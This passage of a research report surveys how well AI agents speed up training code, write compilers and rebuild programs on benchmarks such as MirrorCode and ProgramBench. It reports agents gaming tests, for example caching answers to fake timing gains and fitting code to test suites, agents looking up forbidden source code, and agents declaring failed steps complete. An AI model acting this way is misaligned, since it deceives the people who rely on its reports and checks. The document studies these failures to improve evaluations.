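| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 69.6× | 1.4% |

A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×. Claude passed that level sometime between May and November 2025. A person with a week would presumably get well beyond 4×, so we can't conclude that Mythos Preview was thirteen times as good as a person.

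Anthropic warns against reading the scores as real training speedups. The scores depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and the code for a large training run leaves much less because specialists have already worked on it for years. The kernel in Gemini's training code, for example, sped up by 23%. Comparing models is more informative because they all started from the same program.

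The last column of the table shows another limit. Between February and June 2026 the speedup more than doubled, but the extra time saved was less than 2% of the original time. In a larger job whose other steps take a fixed amount of time, hardly anyone would notice the difference.

Anthropic appears to have ended the series. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) says the company did not run its automated tests of AI research skills on the new model because recent models had already exceeded the best human results on many of them.

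### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun shows how much people can achieve over a long period, which neither AlphaEvolve's results nor Anthropic's test does. It is a public contest to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed score at predicting text in the shortest time. Everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

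In April 2026 METR (2026) published a study of all 77 records. A METR researcher, with help from Claude, graded each record by how deep its idea was and where the idea came from. A shallow idea might be updating a software library or changing one setting. Muon, a new optimiser (the rule that adjusts a network's parameters during training), was at the other end of the scale. The researcher counted it as a breakthrough because other developers adopted it widely.

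Shallow and moderate ideas together produced about 21× of the 31× speedup, and deeper ideas produced the remaining factor of about 1.5. Ideas that contributors took directly from papers or libraries gave 6.7×, ideas they adapted gave 3.0×, and ideas they invented for the contest gave 1.6×, which multiply to roughly the total. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, but a third of the later ones were, as contributors ran out of ready-made techniques.

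AI agents share credit with people for four of the records, all from late 2025 or early 2026. One agent merged several operations into a single kernel, and another improved how a kernel used memory. None of the four ideas was deep, and all were imported or adapted. This is weak evidence that agents lack originality, because if a third of recent records are inventions, four records drawn at random will contain none about one time in five. METR also does not know how many attempts failed before each success, how much compute the agents used, or how closely people directed them. The models' training data may also have included relevant ideas.

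In a July follow-up, METR estimated how much human work the speedups took. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model both suggested about 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup, most of it on ideas that failed. By then the total speedup was 33×, equivalent to about 350 successive gains of 1%. At 16 hours each, those gains would take 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. METR considers the estimate very uncertain.

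*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a later and much longer attempt by agents at a related contest. For two weeks, the AI company Prime Intellect let Codex and Claude Code try to reduce the number of training steps by changing only the optimiser and a few related settings. In about 10,000 runs, which took 14,000 hours of chip time, the agents reduced the number to 2,930, from a human baseline of 2,990. METR estimates that people might have found a 2% gain in about 32 hours of work, though its estimate is for a gain in training time rather than steps. Using so many runs made sense because Prime Intellect had idle chips.

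In a later comparison, agents started at 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Prime Intellect found that Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap. It had closed 41% after the first 24 hours. This result fits poorly with the AI Futures Project's observation that AI scores, unlike people's, level off with more time. Tasks that return a new score after every run may be an exception, since an agent can keep working from that feedback alone.

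### From small models to large ones

Speeding up a small model is useful to an AI company mainly if the same change speeds up a large one, which depends on the type of change. A kernel that computes the same numbers in less time can't make the model worse, so a developer only has to time it on the matrices and chips used in the large run, as Google did. A new optimiser or network design changes what the model learns, and its effect may shrink, disappear or grow as the model gets bigger.

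Developers also used Muon, an optimizer from the speedrun, to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two very large Chinese models. Many other tricks from the speedrun may work only at 124 million parameters, and today's large models often have a different internal design.

Small tests can also make an idea look less valuable than it is. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that algorithms introduced between 2012 and 2023 produced larger efficiency gains in models that used more compute. An agent that keeps whatever scores best on a tiny model would discard an idea that starts to help only at a thousand times the size. This is hard to avoid because testing ideas on large models takes so much compute. AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate, which is plenty to time a kernel but far too little to train a Gemini model.

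The pace of the speedrun is also a poor guide to the pace of the field. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5× a year. METR cites two estimates that the arithmetic needed to match GPT-2 has fallen by only 1.6× to 1.7× a year since 2019. Part of the difference is that the contest measures minutes, which also fall when code uses the chips better. But much of it comes from techniques that leading developers already had and that contributors imported in the first months. Without those techniques, the contest's gain would be about 2.3× a year.

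### Passing the test without doing the job

Suppose a timing test calls a routine a hundred times with the same matrix. The routine could store its first answer and return it the other 99 times. It would look extremely fast but be useless in training. Using a different matrix for each call would prevent this, but someone has to anticipate the trick.

Making many attempts increases the danger. Suppose an agent finds a real improvement once in a thousand attempts, and the test wrongly passes 1% of the bad ones. A thousand attempts then yield about one real improvement and ten false ones. Random variation in timing has a similar effect. If timings have a standard deviation of 1%, the fastest of a thousand versions that change nothing will seem about 3% faster than the original. The developer can correct for this by timing the fastest version again, as Novikov and colleagues did in effect when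 they tested on matrix shapes they had held back.

In the search for ways to multiply matrices, the evaluator also rounded every entry of a solution to a whole or half number, so that an approximate method could not pass as exact. For the attention kernel, it compared each new version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for all possible inputs, which random inputs could not establish.

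Designing the test can itself be a long project. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and ways of scoring that would steer it towards valid solutions. Comparisons between days of automated search and months of engineering should include this time, at least when the test is new. (A developer who already has a good test for one kernel can reuse much of it for the next.)

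People's code can also pass a test without working as they intended. For months, the speedrun's code contained a setting that the compiled program silently ignored. Contributors kept setting records, so the timer and the target score did not reveal the fault. An AI agent called Station eventually found it.

Code that passes its tests is less likely to be useful in ordinary programming than in kernel work. METR's *Notes* report a March 2026 finding on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives agents real bug reports and scores their repairs with automatic tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed. The kernel results are more trustworthy partly because speed is easier to specify than a good repair.

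### From speedups to dates

Cutting training time by 1% takes about a day off a three-month run. In the earlier example, effective compute grew sixfold a year. At that rate, a 1% saving brings every later capability forward by about two days (log(1/0.99) / log 6 of a year). To gain a month, a developer would need about fifteen such savings that its engineers would not have found anyway. The same formula applied to Anthropic's 52× would give more than two years, so a forecaster who treated that score as a real training speedup could be badly wrong.

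The engineering time that AlphaEvolve saves may matter more than the 1% it cut from Gemini's training time. Each new generation of chips needs its own kernels, and if tuning them takes days, the developer can use the chips at full speed months earlier. The engineers can also work on something else. How much sooner the next model arrives depends on whether kernels were delaying it.

These tests show when models gained a skill more firmly than they show when the models that skill might help build will arrive. By November 2025, Claude could speed up code more than a person could in a working day, when the code had plenty of room for improvement and a reliable check. When METR tested Mythos 5.1 for the September system card, it found the model markedly better than earlier ones at a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, although it thought Anthropic might have trained the model on similar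 tasks. The model was still below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual argument. METR suspects that strength on tasks with abundant feedback is not enough for a drastic acceleration, because much of AI research offers less feedback.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much the remaining work limits the speedup. If half the time it takes to develop a new model goes into work with a quick and reliable test, agents that did this half instantly would double the pace of development. They would have to speed up the other half to go beyond a doubling.

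## The C compiler written by sixteen agents

Writing a compiler is a longer project than speeding up a single routine, because thousands of changes have to fit together before the compiler can handle a large program. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how sixteen agents wrote one in two weeks. Anthropic released the code with its full history of changes, so this is one of the few long agent projects that outsiders can inspect.

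### What a compiler does

A compiler translates a program from the language people write it in into instructions that a chip can execute. Given a line of C such as `total = price + tax * 2`, it splits the text into names and symbols and works out their structure, so that the multiplication comes before the addition. It checks that the names exist and have suitable types. Then it rewrites the program in an *intermediate representation*, a simpler language in which wasted work is easier to find and remove. It turns the result into instructions for a particular kind of chip. An assembler converts the instructions to bytes, and a linker joins the bytes from many files into one program.

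Each stage relies on the stages before it, and mistakes often appear far from their source. *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a compiler that Claude wrote later, which misread the C code for a backspace as the letter b. The compiler reported no error, but in the operating system it compiled, typing b acted as a backspace. Someone investigating this would naturally start with the keyboard code, even though it was correct.

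### The harness

Carlini gave each agent its own container, a sealed-off environment with a private copy of the files. The agents shared a repository, which stored the code and its history. Each agent then went through the same cycle.

1. An endless loop started a new session of Claude Opus 4.6, always with the same prompt. The prompt described the compiler and told the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work and continue until the result was perfect.
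2. The new session had no memory of earlier ones, so the agent began with the README and progress files that previous sessions had left in the repository.
3. The agent picked a task, usually the next most obvious problem, and locked it by adding a text file with a name like `parse_if_statement.txt` to a folder of current tasks. If two agents tried to lock the same task, Git, the program that manages the repository, forced the second to pick another.
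4. The agent wrote code and ran tests in its private copy.
5. It merged the other agents' latest changes into its own, sorted out any conflicts, sent the result to the shared repository and removed the lock.
6. The loop started the next session in a fresh container.

No agent was in charge, and the agents could communicate only through the repository. An agent stuck on a bug would often keep a list of failed approaches so that a later session would not repeat them. Carlini assigned a few permanent roles. One agent merged duplicate code, because models often write a function that already exists elsewhere. Others made the compiler itself faster, improved the code it produced, maintained the documentation, and criticised the design from the viewpoint of a Rust programmer, since the compiler was written in Rust.

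Carlini put the most effort into the tests and feedback. Long test reports filled the context window with useless text, so the tests printed only a few lines and wrote the details to a log file that agents could search. The agents also had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent ran the same sample every time, so it could notice when a test that used to pass began to fail, and the samples varied between agents so that together they covered more of the suite.

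### What the agents produced

The agents wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. It could build a working copy of Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V chips, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It also compiled the database PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. In *We tasked Opus 4.6 using agent teams to build a C Compiler*, a Hacker News discussion started by the user modeless, an engineer compared the agents' effort with the nearly ten years he or she had spent at Google getting the Clang compiler to build Linux. The engineer added that the next milestone was correct output, a problem not yet solved even in professional compilers.

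The agents generated 140 million tokens, or 1,400 for each line of the finished compiler. A line of code takes perhaps ten to fifteen tokens, so about 1% of the output ended up in the compiler. The rest went into reasoning, commands, notes, tests and code that later sessions replaced.

METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours. At a hundred finished lines a day, a programmer would need about four years to write 100,000 lines. Even an expert who worked ten times as fast would need around 800 hours. The agents could go so far beyond their measured horizon because each session had to complete only a small part of the work and could use the tests to check that part. A model's time horizon is therefore a poor upper limit on the size of projects that a developer can divide up and check.

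### Sixteen agents and one bug

At first, the agents could easily divide the work because hundreds of separate tests were failing and each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different small program to compile. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was a single enormous task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents made no more progress than one.

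Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A kernel can combine files from two compilers if both follow the same conventions, so a new test harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files compiled with Claude's compiler. If it failed, the harness could switch some of those files to GCC and try again. By halving the list of suspects each time, the harness can find one faulty file among a thousand in about ten builds. Each agent had its own selection of files, so the agents now found different bugs and could fix them in parallel.

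With GCC, the agents could run many separate design-test cycles instead of one test at the end of a long chain of dependent work. Some dependence remained because certain pairs of files failed together even though each worked without the other, so the agents also had to search for those pairs.

The method requires an existing program that already does the whole job. An AI company could use it to replace old training code by swapping in one new component at a time and comparing the results. It would help much less with training code for an untried design, because there would be no correct version to supply the other components.

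### Where the project stalled

Towards the end, new features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked. Carlini set up automatic checks to block changes that broke existing code, and he tried hard to fix the compiler's remaining faults but did not fully succeed. The earlier calculation for dependent steps did not account for the new errors that repairs introduce. Once the average repair breaks as much as it fixes, further sessions bring no progress.

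One fault was that Claude's compiler could not produce small enough code for the old 16-bit mode in which an x86 computer starts. Linux allows 32 kilobytes for this code, and the compiler produced more than 60, so it called GCC for that part. The compiler's own assembler and linker were still unreliable, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. Even with every optimisation turned on, the compiler produced less efficient programs than GCC did with none.

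The agents later made some progress. Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, the project's README, describes a built-in assembler and linker and lists PostgreSQL among the programs that compile with them and pass their own tests. Claude also wrote the README, except for one paragraph in which a human warns that the rest may contain false claims and recommends against using the compiler. One known limitation is that the compiler accepts but ignores C's `_Atomic` label, which marks values that several parts of a program may change at the same time. A program that needs the label could pass its tests for months and then fail when two changes coincide.

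Carlini had given the same project to earlier models in the Claude 4 series. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a functional compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce one that passed large test suites, but its compiler could not compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 came out less than three months later, and its compiler built Linux. This looks like the abrupt gain in capability expected of dependent work, though the choice of milestone makes the jump look bigger. A compiler that gets three of the kernel's files wrong may fail to produce a bootable kernel, just like one that gets three hundred wrong. Carlini also does not report what budget or harness the earlier models had, so some of the difference may come from the team of agents and its tests rather than from the model.

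### Lattner's review

Chris Lattner, who created Clang and the LLVM compiler system it runs on, examined the repository two weeks after its release. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) called the project real progress and a milestone for the industry. Earlier coding tools could write functions, but these agents had kept the architecture of a large system coherent. The first major change laid out that architecture almost all at once, and the design followed standard practice closely enough that LLVM developers would recognise many of the terms. Lattner described the result as "a competent textbook implementation", the kind a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project.

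Lattner was more interested in the compiler's mistakes. Several design choices seemed intended to pass the tests, where a human engineer would have looked for a general solution. Lattner concluded that the compiler would not generalise well beyond its test suite, and found support for this in the project's list of reported bugs. The 99% pass rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agents had spent two weeks trying to raise it.

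Lattner also saw "nothing novel" in the code. Compilers have advanced through new intermediate representations and new ways of organising optimisation, and there is no test suite for an idea nobody has had yet. On this view, AI automates implementation, and deciding what to build becomes the scarce skill. The compiler doesn't show whether agents can invent such things, because Carlini asked for compatibility with GCC and specified a well-known kind of intermediate representation. But it shows that agents can complete a large project without inventing anything, and much of the software at an AI company requires no invention.

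### What the agents owed to people

*evaluating claude c compiler* (2026) describes two reactions to the compiler. Some people saw it as proof that agents could carry out real systems projects. Others pointed out that compilers are a solved problem, with many examples online for a model to learn from.

Edwards (2026) makes the sceptical case in *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*. A C compiler is close to an ideal task for agents because the specification is decades old, thorough test suites exist and GCC can supply the right answer. Most software projects have none of these, and deciding what the tests should be is often the hard part. The $20,000 figure excludes Carlini's labour, the cost of training the model and the decades of work behind the test suites. Edwards also objects to Carlini's term "clean-room implementation", which traditionally means that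 the programmers have never seen the original code. The agents had no internet access, but their model had almost certainly been trained on GCC and Clang. Lattner thinks that Claude effectively translated large parts of both into Rust, but he finds it ridiculous to hold this against the compiler, because he learned from GCC himself while building Clang.

Memory of existing compilers can't explain the whole result, because the earlier Claude models failed despite presumably having trained on much the same public code. They probably lacked the ability to find and repair faults across a large program, a skill that also matters in unfamiliar projects.

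Carlini's contribution is harder to discount. No human wrote any of the compiler's code, but when all sixteen agents were stuck on the kernel, Carlini came up with the GCC method that got them moving again. Without it, more sessions would have produced more copies of the same fix. The two weeks are therefore a fair measure of how fast agents can write a compiler once an expert has built the tests and is available to notice when the tests stop being useful. They are little help in estimating how long a project would take if the expert's part were most of the work.

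### Later compilers and kernels

Several people have since given newer models similar jobs. In June 2026, *js262-faceoff* (Seconds_0, 2026) had models write a JavaScript engine, a program that runs the code in web pages, from scratch in eight hours plus an hour to finish up. It scored each engine by the share of 91,280 official test cases it passed. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 65.1%, Opus 4.8 88.9% and Claude Fable 5 97.7%, compared with 86.2% for QuickJS-NG, a mature engine written by people. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs in a later round of the contest varied a good deal. The agents could also practise on the official tests, which makes the fault that Lattner found more likely. GPT-5.5's engine, for instance, passed 45.7% of the cases but gave wrong results on all six programs in a separate benchmark.

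In another round, agents had to repair the best engine's remaining failures without breaking anything that worked. Five of eight runs broke something and were eliminated, and all five had relied on samples of the tests. A random 10% sample will miss a change that breaks two cases 81% of the time (0.9²). Carlini's fast option carries the same risk, so a developer who uses it still has to run the full suite before accepting a change.

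Edwards had suggested that agents hit a practical ceiling at around 100,000 lines. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a C compiler of about 220,000 lines written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive Chinese model. Manager agents divided the work among other agents and reviewed each change before accepting it. Every folder could hold a note on what its code had to provide to the rest of the program. The project took 1,019 sessions over 123 hours, and the model charges were $44, about 450 times less than Carlini spent. It was an easier job than Carlini's, since the largest program in its reported tests was the database SQLite, not Linux.

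Huang and colleagues also checked whether repairs lasted, using 100 programs from Csmith, a tool that generates random C code to expose compiler bugs. The compiler handled 61 at first and 93 after repairs, and the other seven also timed out under Clang. All 93 still passed after further changes. In a separate project, a program for drawing 3D graphics, one round of work fixed 39 failing test pages and broke five others.

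The set of tests can also change. When Huang and colleagues had DeepSeek continue a compiler begun by another model, the number of cases in one suite fell from 1,870 to 1,820, and the compiler passed all 1,820. The project's records give reasons for the exclusions, but some cases were excluded because they used features the compiler did not support. The perfect score is less impressive because the agents helped choose the tests.

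Monperrus gave a single agent running Claude Sonnet 5 very little help. The agent wrote a small operating system in 35 minutes, then spent 6.2 hours of activity on an assembler, a C compiler and a linker to build it. Of the 28 human prompts in the session, 14 were nudges of three words or fewer, such as "go". While replacing GCC and the other existing tools, the agent used them as a reference, much as Carlini had. Later it compiled the compiler's source code with the compiler itself, used the result to compile the source again, and checked that the two versions matched byte for byte. This test needs no reference or list of correct answers, but a compiler can pass it and still mistranslate something that its own code never uses. Booting the operating system caught some of those faults. Of the 113 defects the agent fixed, 45 had produced no error message.

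This operating system runs one program at a time and has no protection between programs, so it avoids many of the dependencies that make a full operating system hard to build. Ginux is closer to a full one. *Ginux* (Kurtzer, October 2026) reports that one continuous agent task produced it in eleven days, and that it can start Rocky Linux 10 and run some unmodified Linux programs. It has about 139,000 lines of code and cost around $8,000 in model charges, according to Huxiu's *CentOS创始人用Codex在11天内编写13.9万行Rust内核Ginux，可启动Rocky Linux 10* (2026). Kurtzer, a founder of the Linux distribution CentOS, chose the architecture, set the milestones, decided what counted as success and helped interpret failures. Ginux supports little hardware and has had no independent security audit, and Kurtzer describes it as a research prototype.

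## Rebuilding and extending whole programs

Each of the compiler and operating-system projects had its own harness, budget and human help, so it is hard to tell how much of the result to credit to the model. *The Epoch Brief* (26 June 2026) announced MirrorCode, a benchmark built by Epoch AI and METR that holds these factors constant. In it, agents rebuild existing programs from scratch without human help.

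### How MirrorCode works

The benchmark has 25 target programs, among them Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, interpreters and compression software. All of them run from the command line, which means that a user types a command and the program prints its output. As Epoch AI describes the task, an agent receives these materials:

- the compiled program, which it can run with any input but cannot read
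- documentation for the program
- example tests, and a tool that scores the agent's code against them at any time.

The agent has no internet access, so it can't look up the source code or download libraries. It has to design and write a new program that prints exactly what the original prints, including error messages.

Each target has hundreds or thousands of tests, and about a third of them are hidden from the agent. Without hidden tests, the agent could write a lookup table that stores the right output for every test input. Scoring runs on a separate system without the original program, so the agent's program can't secretly call the original to do its work. Epoch AI also told agents to cheat if they could, and none succeeded against the current version.

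The specification is about as exact as one can be. If the documentation doesn't make clear what a command does with an empty file, the agent can quickly check by running the original program. The work is still long-running development, since the agent must choose a structure for the whole program and keep to it.

Many coding benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. Epoch AI instead allowed a billion tokens per attempt on most programs and set no time limit.

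### Gotree and the larger programs

In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that this took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks, which is 80 to 680 working hours, or 6 to 49 times as long as the agent took. That range is too wide to place gotree precisely on METR's time-horizon chart, but even 80 hours is far above the twelve-hour horizon of the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had also rebuilt gotree by April, according to an Epoch AI summary in Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026).

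The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% on the whole benchmark, the highest of any model at launch, and that every model failed on the most complex programs. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

It is less clear how much a larger budget would help. In April, agents were still making progress on the harder programs when they reached their token limits. Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.6 could plausibly rebuild Pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code, if it had more tokens. For the June release, Epoch AI let an agent work on one of the largest programs for 19 days without human intervention, which cost $2,600. So far, budgets of that size have not been enough for the most complex programs.

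The leaderboard that Epoch AI now maintains is harder than the original benchmark. It leaves out the small programs and keeps 15 medium and large ones. Each model has to rebuild every program in two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada, and gets three attempts at each, which makes 90 runs. An attempt can use up to ten billion tokens but must end after seven days, so the 19-day run would have been stopped after little more than a third of its time. Because of these differences, leaderboard scores aren't comparable with the 56%.

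### One failed test in 2,001

The best rebuilt versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a little-used command for editing date annotations. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if every test passes, so gotree, the benchmark's most famous result, counts as unsolved, even though Epoch AI considers the rebuilt program near-perfect.

Requiring a program to pass every test is very demanding when there are many tests, for the same reason that long chains of dependent steps tend to fail. If each of 2,001 tests had an independent 99.9% chance of passing, a program would pass all of them only 13.5% of the time. Real failures are less independent, because one bug often breaks many tests, but the score still depends heavily on rare features.

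The last test matters more for some uses than others. A biologist who never edits dates loses nothing if the program fails it, but an AI company replacing a program that marks a model's answers has more reason to insist on an exact match, because a small difference in marking could look like a change in the model.

Memorisation is a more serious problem for the benchmark. The targets are open-source programs, so the models probably saw the original code during training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on others that did, the opposite of what we would expect if they were mainly reciting. The comparison isn't conclusive, because famous programs are more likely to be memorised and also tend to be larger. Epoch AI does not rule out that memorisation helped.

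### Two hundred programs and no complete solution

In May 2026, a month before MirrorCode came out, researchers at Meta and two universities gave agents almost the same job and got very different results. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) used 200 programs, from small command-line tools to the video processor FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. None of the nine models tested fully reproduced any of them. Claude Opus 4.7 again did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on six of the 200 programs (3%).

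Program size does not explain the gap. Half of the programs had fewer than about 8,600 lines, roughly half as many as gotree, and the smallest had 212. But the conditions were quite different.

| | MirrorCode, June 2026 | ProgramBench, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can use | compiled program, documentation, about two-thirds of the tests | compiled program, documentation |
| Limit on each attempt | usually 1 billion tokens, no time limit | 1,000 steps, 6 hours |
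| Cost with Claude Opus 4.7 | $251 (gotree) | $3.81 (average) |
| Condition for success | every test passes | every test passes |
| Best score | 56% | 0% |

On ProgramBench, agents had a less complete specification. Yang and colleagues had an AI agent write the tests while reading the source code, adding more to try to cover every line. The agents being evaluated could only run the program and read its user documentation. An audit found no test that used an undocumented command, so in principle these agents could have discovered everything they needed, but doing so could be extremely hard. For example, a guide to FFmpeg explains how to request a video format, but not how the format lays out each frame. An agent writing a decoder would have to work that out from examples of input and output.

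Agents also used few of the calls they were allowed. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 93 calls per program out of a possible 1,000, and GPT-5.4 averaged 16, so the official limits can't have been the main obstacle. It seems more likely that agents stopped because they had no failing test to show that the work was unfinished. If so, the missing tests largely explain the low number of calls. Yang and colleagues also used a deliberately minimal harness, which did little to encourage agents to continue.

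Both benchmarks used the same scoring rule, but it is much harsher when all the tests are hidden. Half of the ProgramBench programs had more than 770 tests, so even an agent with a 99% chance of passing each one would almost never pass them all. In MirrorCode, the agent can find and fix most such failures before it submits. Nobody has published results for the same programs under both conditions, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed. The zero result also dates from May, before several generations of stronger models.

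Yang and colleagues ran two side experiments that help in judging both benchmarks. In the first, they gave agents internet access but told them not to cheat. A panel of AI judges flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of the programs for the three stronger models, and most of the cheating was looking up the source code. In the second, they required agents to use a different programming language from the original. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored lower, but all three GPT models scored higher. A model that depended on memorised code should have scored lower, so memory may matter more for some models than for others.

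### Agents that extend their own code

In both benchmarks, the target stays the same throughout. Programmers more often finish a first version and then get a request that their design did not anticipate. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) recreates this situation with 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, an agent gets a new specification and its own code from the previous checkpoint. It starts with an empty context window and cannot see the tests or later specifications.

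In one of the problems, the agent has to build a tool for searching source code. The first version only has to search Python files. The next must also handle JavaScript and C++, and later ones must search by the structure of the code, repair what they find, and support Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every part of the first version can pass the first set of tests, but will then have to rewrite much of the program twice.

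None of 15 models completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 14.8% of checkpoints. This score is strict because each checkpoint repeats all earlier tests, so a bug that the agent never fixes will fail every later checkpoint. On the tests for new requirements alone, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints. It passed 66.8% counting only the main features that the specification mentions or shows in an example. Across the models, the pass rate for these main features fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the final one, while the cost per checkpoint more than doubled.

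Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code itself changed. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. *Erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they first give each function a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity is the number of independent paths through the function, which rises with every "if" and every loop. Erosion is the fraction of the total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with complexity 20, and ten functions of 25 lines with complexity 4. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and the small ones have 4 × √25 = 20 each, or 200 together, so erosion is 50%. If the agent adds a new feature to the large function, with 21 more lines and five more paths, its mass becomes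 25 × √121 = 275 and erosion rises to 58%. The program may still work, but the next person or agent to change that function has more to understand.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. The human projects also deteriorated less often and by smaller amounts. Instructions to write clean code reduced the initial verbosity by up to a third but did not slow the later decline. They also made each checkpoint about 12% more expensive and slightly lowered the share of correct solutions.

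There is only weak evidence that agents fail later checkpoints because their code has decayed. GPT-5.5 wrote the least eroded code and had the best score, but Kimi K2.6, which wrote some of the most eroded and most verbose code, passed the same number of checkpoints as GPT-5.4, which wrote some of the cleanest. Later checkpoints may simply be harder. The problems also have at most eight checkpoints, and untidy code may take much longer than that to become a serious obstacle.

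### Chains of larger requests

The checkpoints in SlopCodeBench are small, and GPT-5.5 spent an average of six minutes on each. In November, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested newer models on much larger steps in *Multi-step SWE*. Each of their 69 tasks consists of 5 to 15 requests, and an agent has two to four hours for each request. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and then upgrades it, version by version, to 5.5. The first step alone can be a big project, and the reference solution for the first version of a PHP interpreter has about 37,000 lines.

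Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of the individual steps but completing only 18.5% of the tasks. 38 of the 69 tasks were not completed by any model. If every step had an independent 56.8% chance of success, a typical task of eight steps would succeed about 1% of the time, so the successes are concentrated in certain tasks. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Part of that difference may come from errors that agents carried forward, and part from some tasks being harder throughout. Separating the two would require giving agents a correct version of the earlier steps, which Zeng and colleagues plan to do. They note that performance also declines as work accumulates in several other benchmarks with chains of changes.

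Agents seldom ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no shortcoming. It had usually stopped once the public tests or its own tests passed, and its own tests repeated any misreading of the specification. One agent's program for laying out web pages passed all the public tests, including two on a feature called floats, but failed hidden tests that included 22 on floats. In the successful runs, agents more often compared their work with something independent. For example, one agent upgraded a component of an old application, compared the result with the original, noticed that two requests now behaved differently, and reversed the upgrade.

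Zeng and colleagues also tried to cheat their own tests before releasing them. One cheat, an encryption routine that stored its answers like the matrix routine imagined earlier, was timed at 194 times the speed of the original. The legitimate reference solution was timed at 38 times the original speed. To prevent this kind of cheating, the timer now changes the input on every call.

The results differ greatly between kinds of work.

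| Kind of work | What happens to the program's behaviour | Tasks completed, all models | Tasks completed, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making existing code faster | stays the same | 15.0% | 45.8% |
| Moving old code to newer tools | stays the same, apart from documented changes | 13.9% | 19.2% |
| Adding features | grows | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| Upgrading to new versions of a standard | grows and partly changes | 2.9% | 8.8% |

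Agents completed tasks roughly three to five times as often when the program's behaviour was supposed to stay the same as when it was supposed to change. Some of this gap also arises because agents start optimisation and migration tasks with working code that people wrote, but have to write the first version themselves in all the upgrade tasks and most of the feature tasks. Still, every upgrade comes with a published specification, and usually with sample tests, so agents didn't have to guess what somebody wanted. The difficulty was in satisfying a long series of exact specifications with one program.

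A large task can still be hard when the program's required behaviour is already fixed. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) has 20 tasks in which an agent moves an entire program to a different technology. One task is to make all 358,000 lines of SQLite run on WebAssembly, a format that lets programs run in a browser. On 13 of the tasks, no model succeeded. On four tasks, some attempts passed the tests of behaviour, but none passed the benchmark's fuller checks. A program can behave correctly while part of it still relies on the old technology, so someone has to specify how the new code should be built as well as what it should do.

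### Exact specifications in AI development

Some of an AI company's software resembles a MirrorCode target. An agent replacing an old data pipeline or evaluation program can check the new program's output against the old one's, much as GCC was used to check the C compiler, so it can work for days without asking anyone what the code should do. The gotree result suggests that by mid-2026 agents could do this for programs of around 16,000 lines, perhaps with a rare fault.

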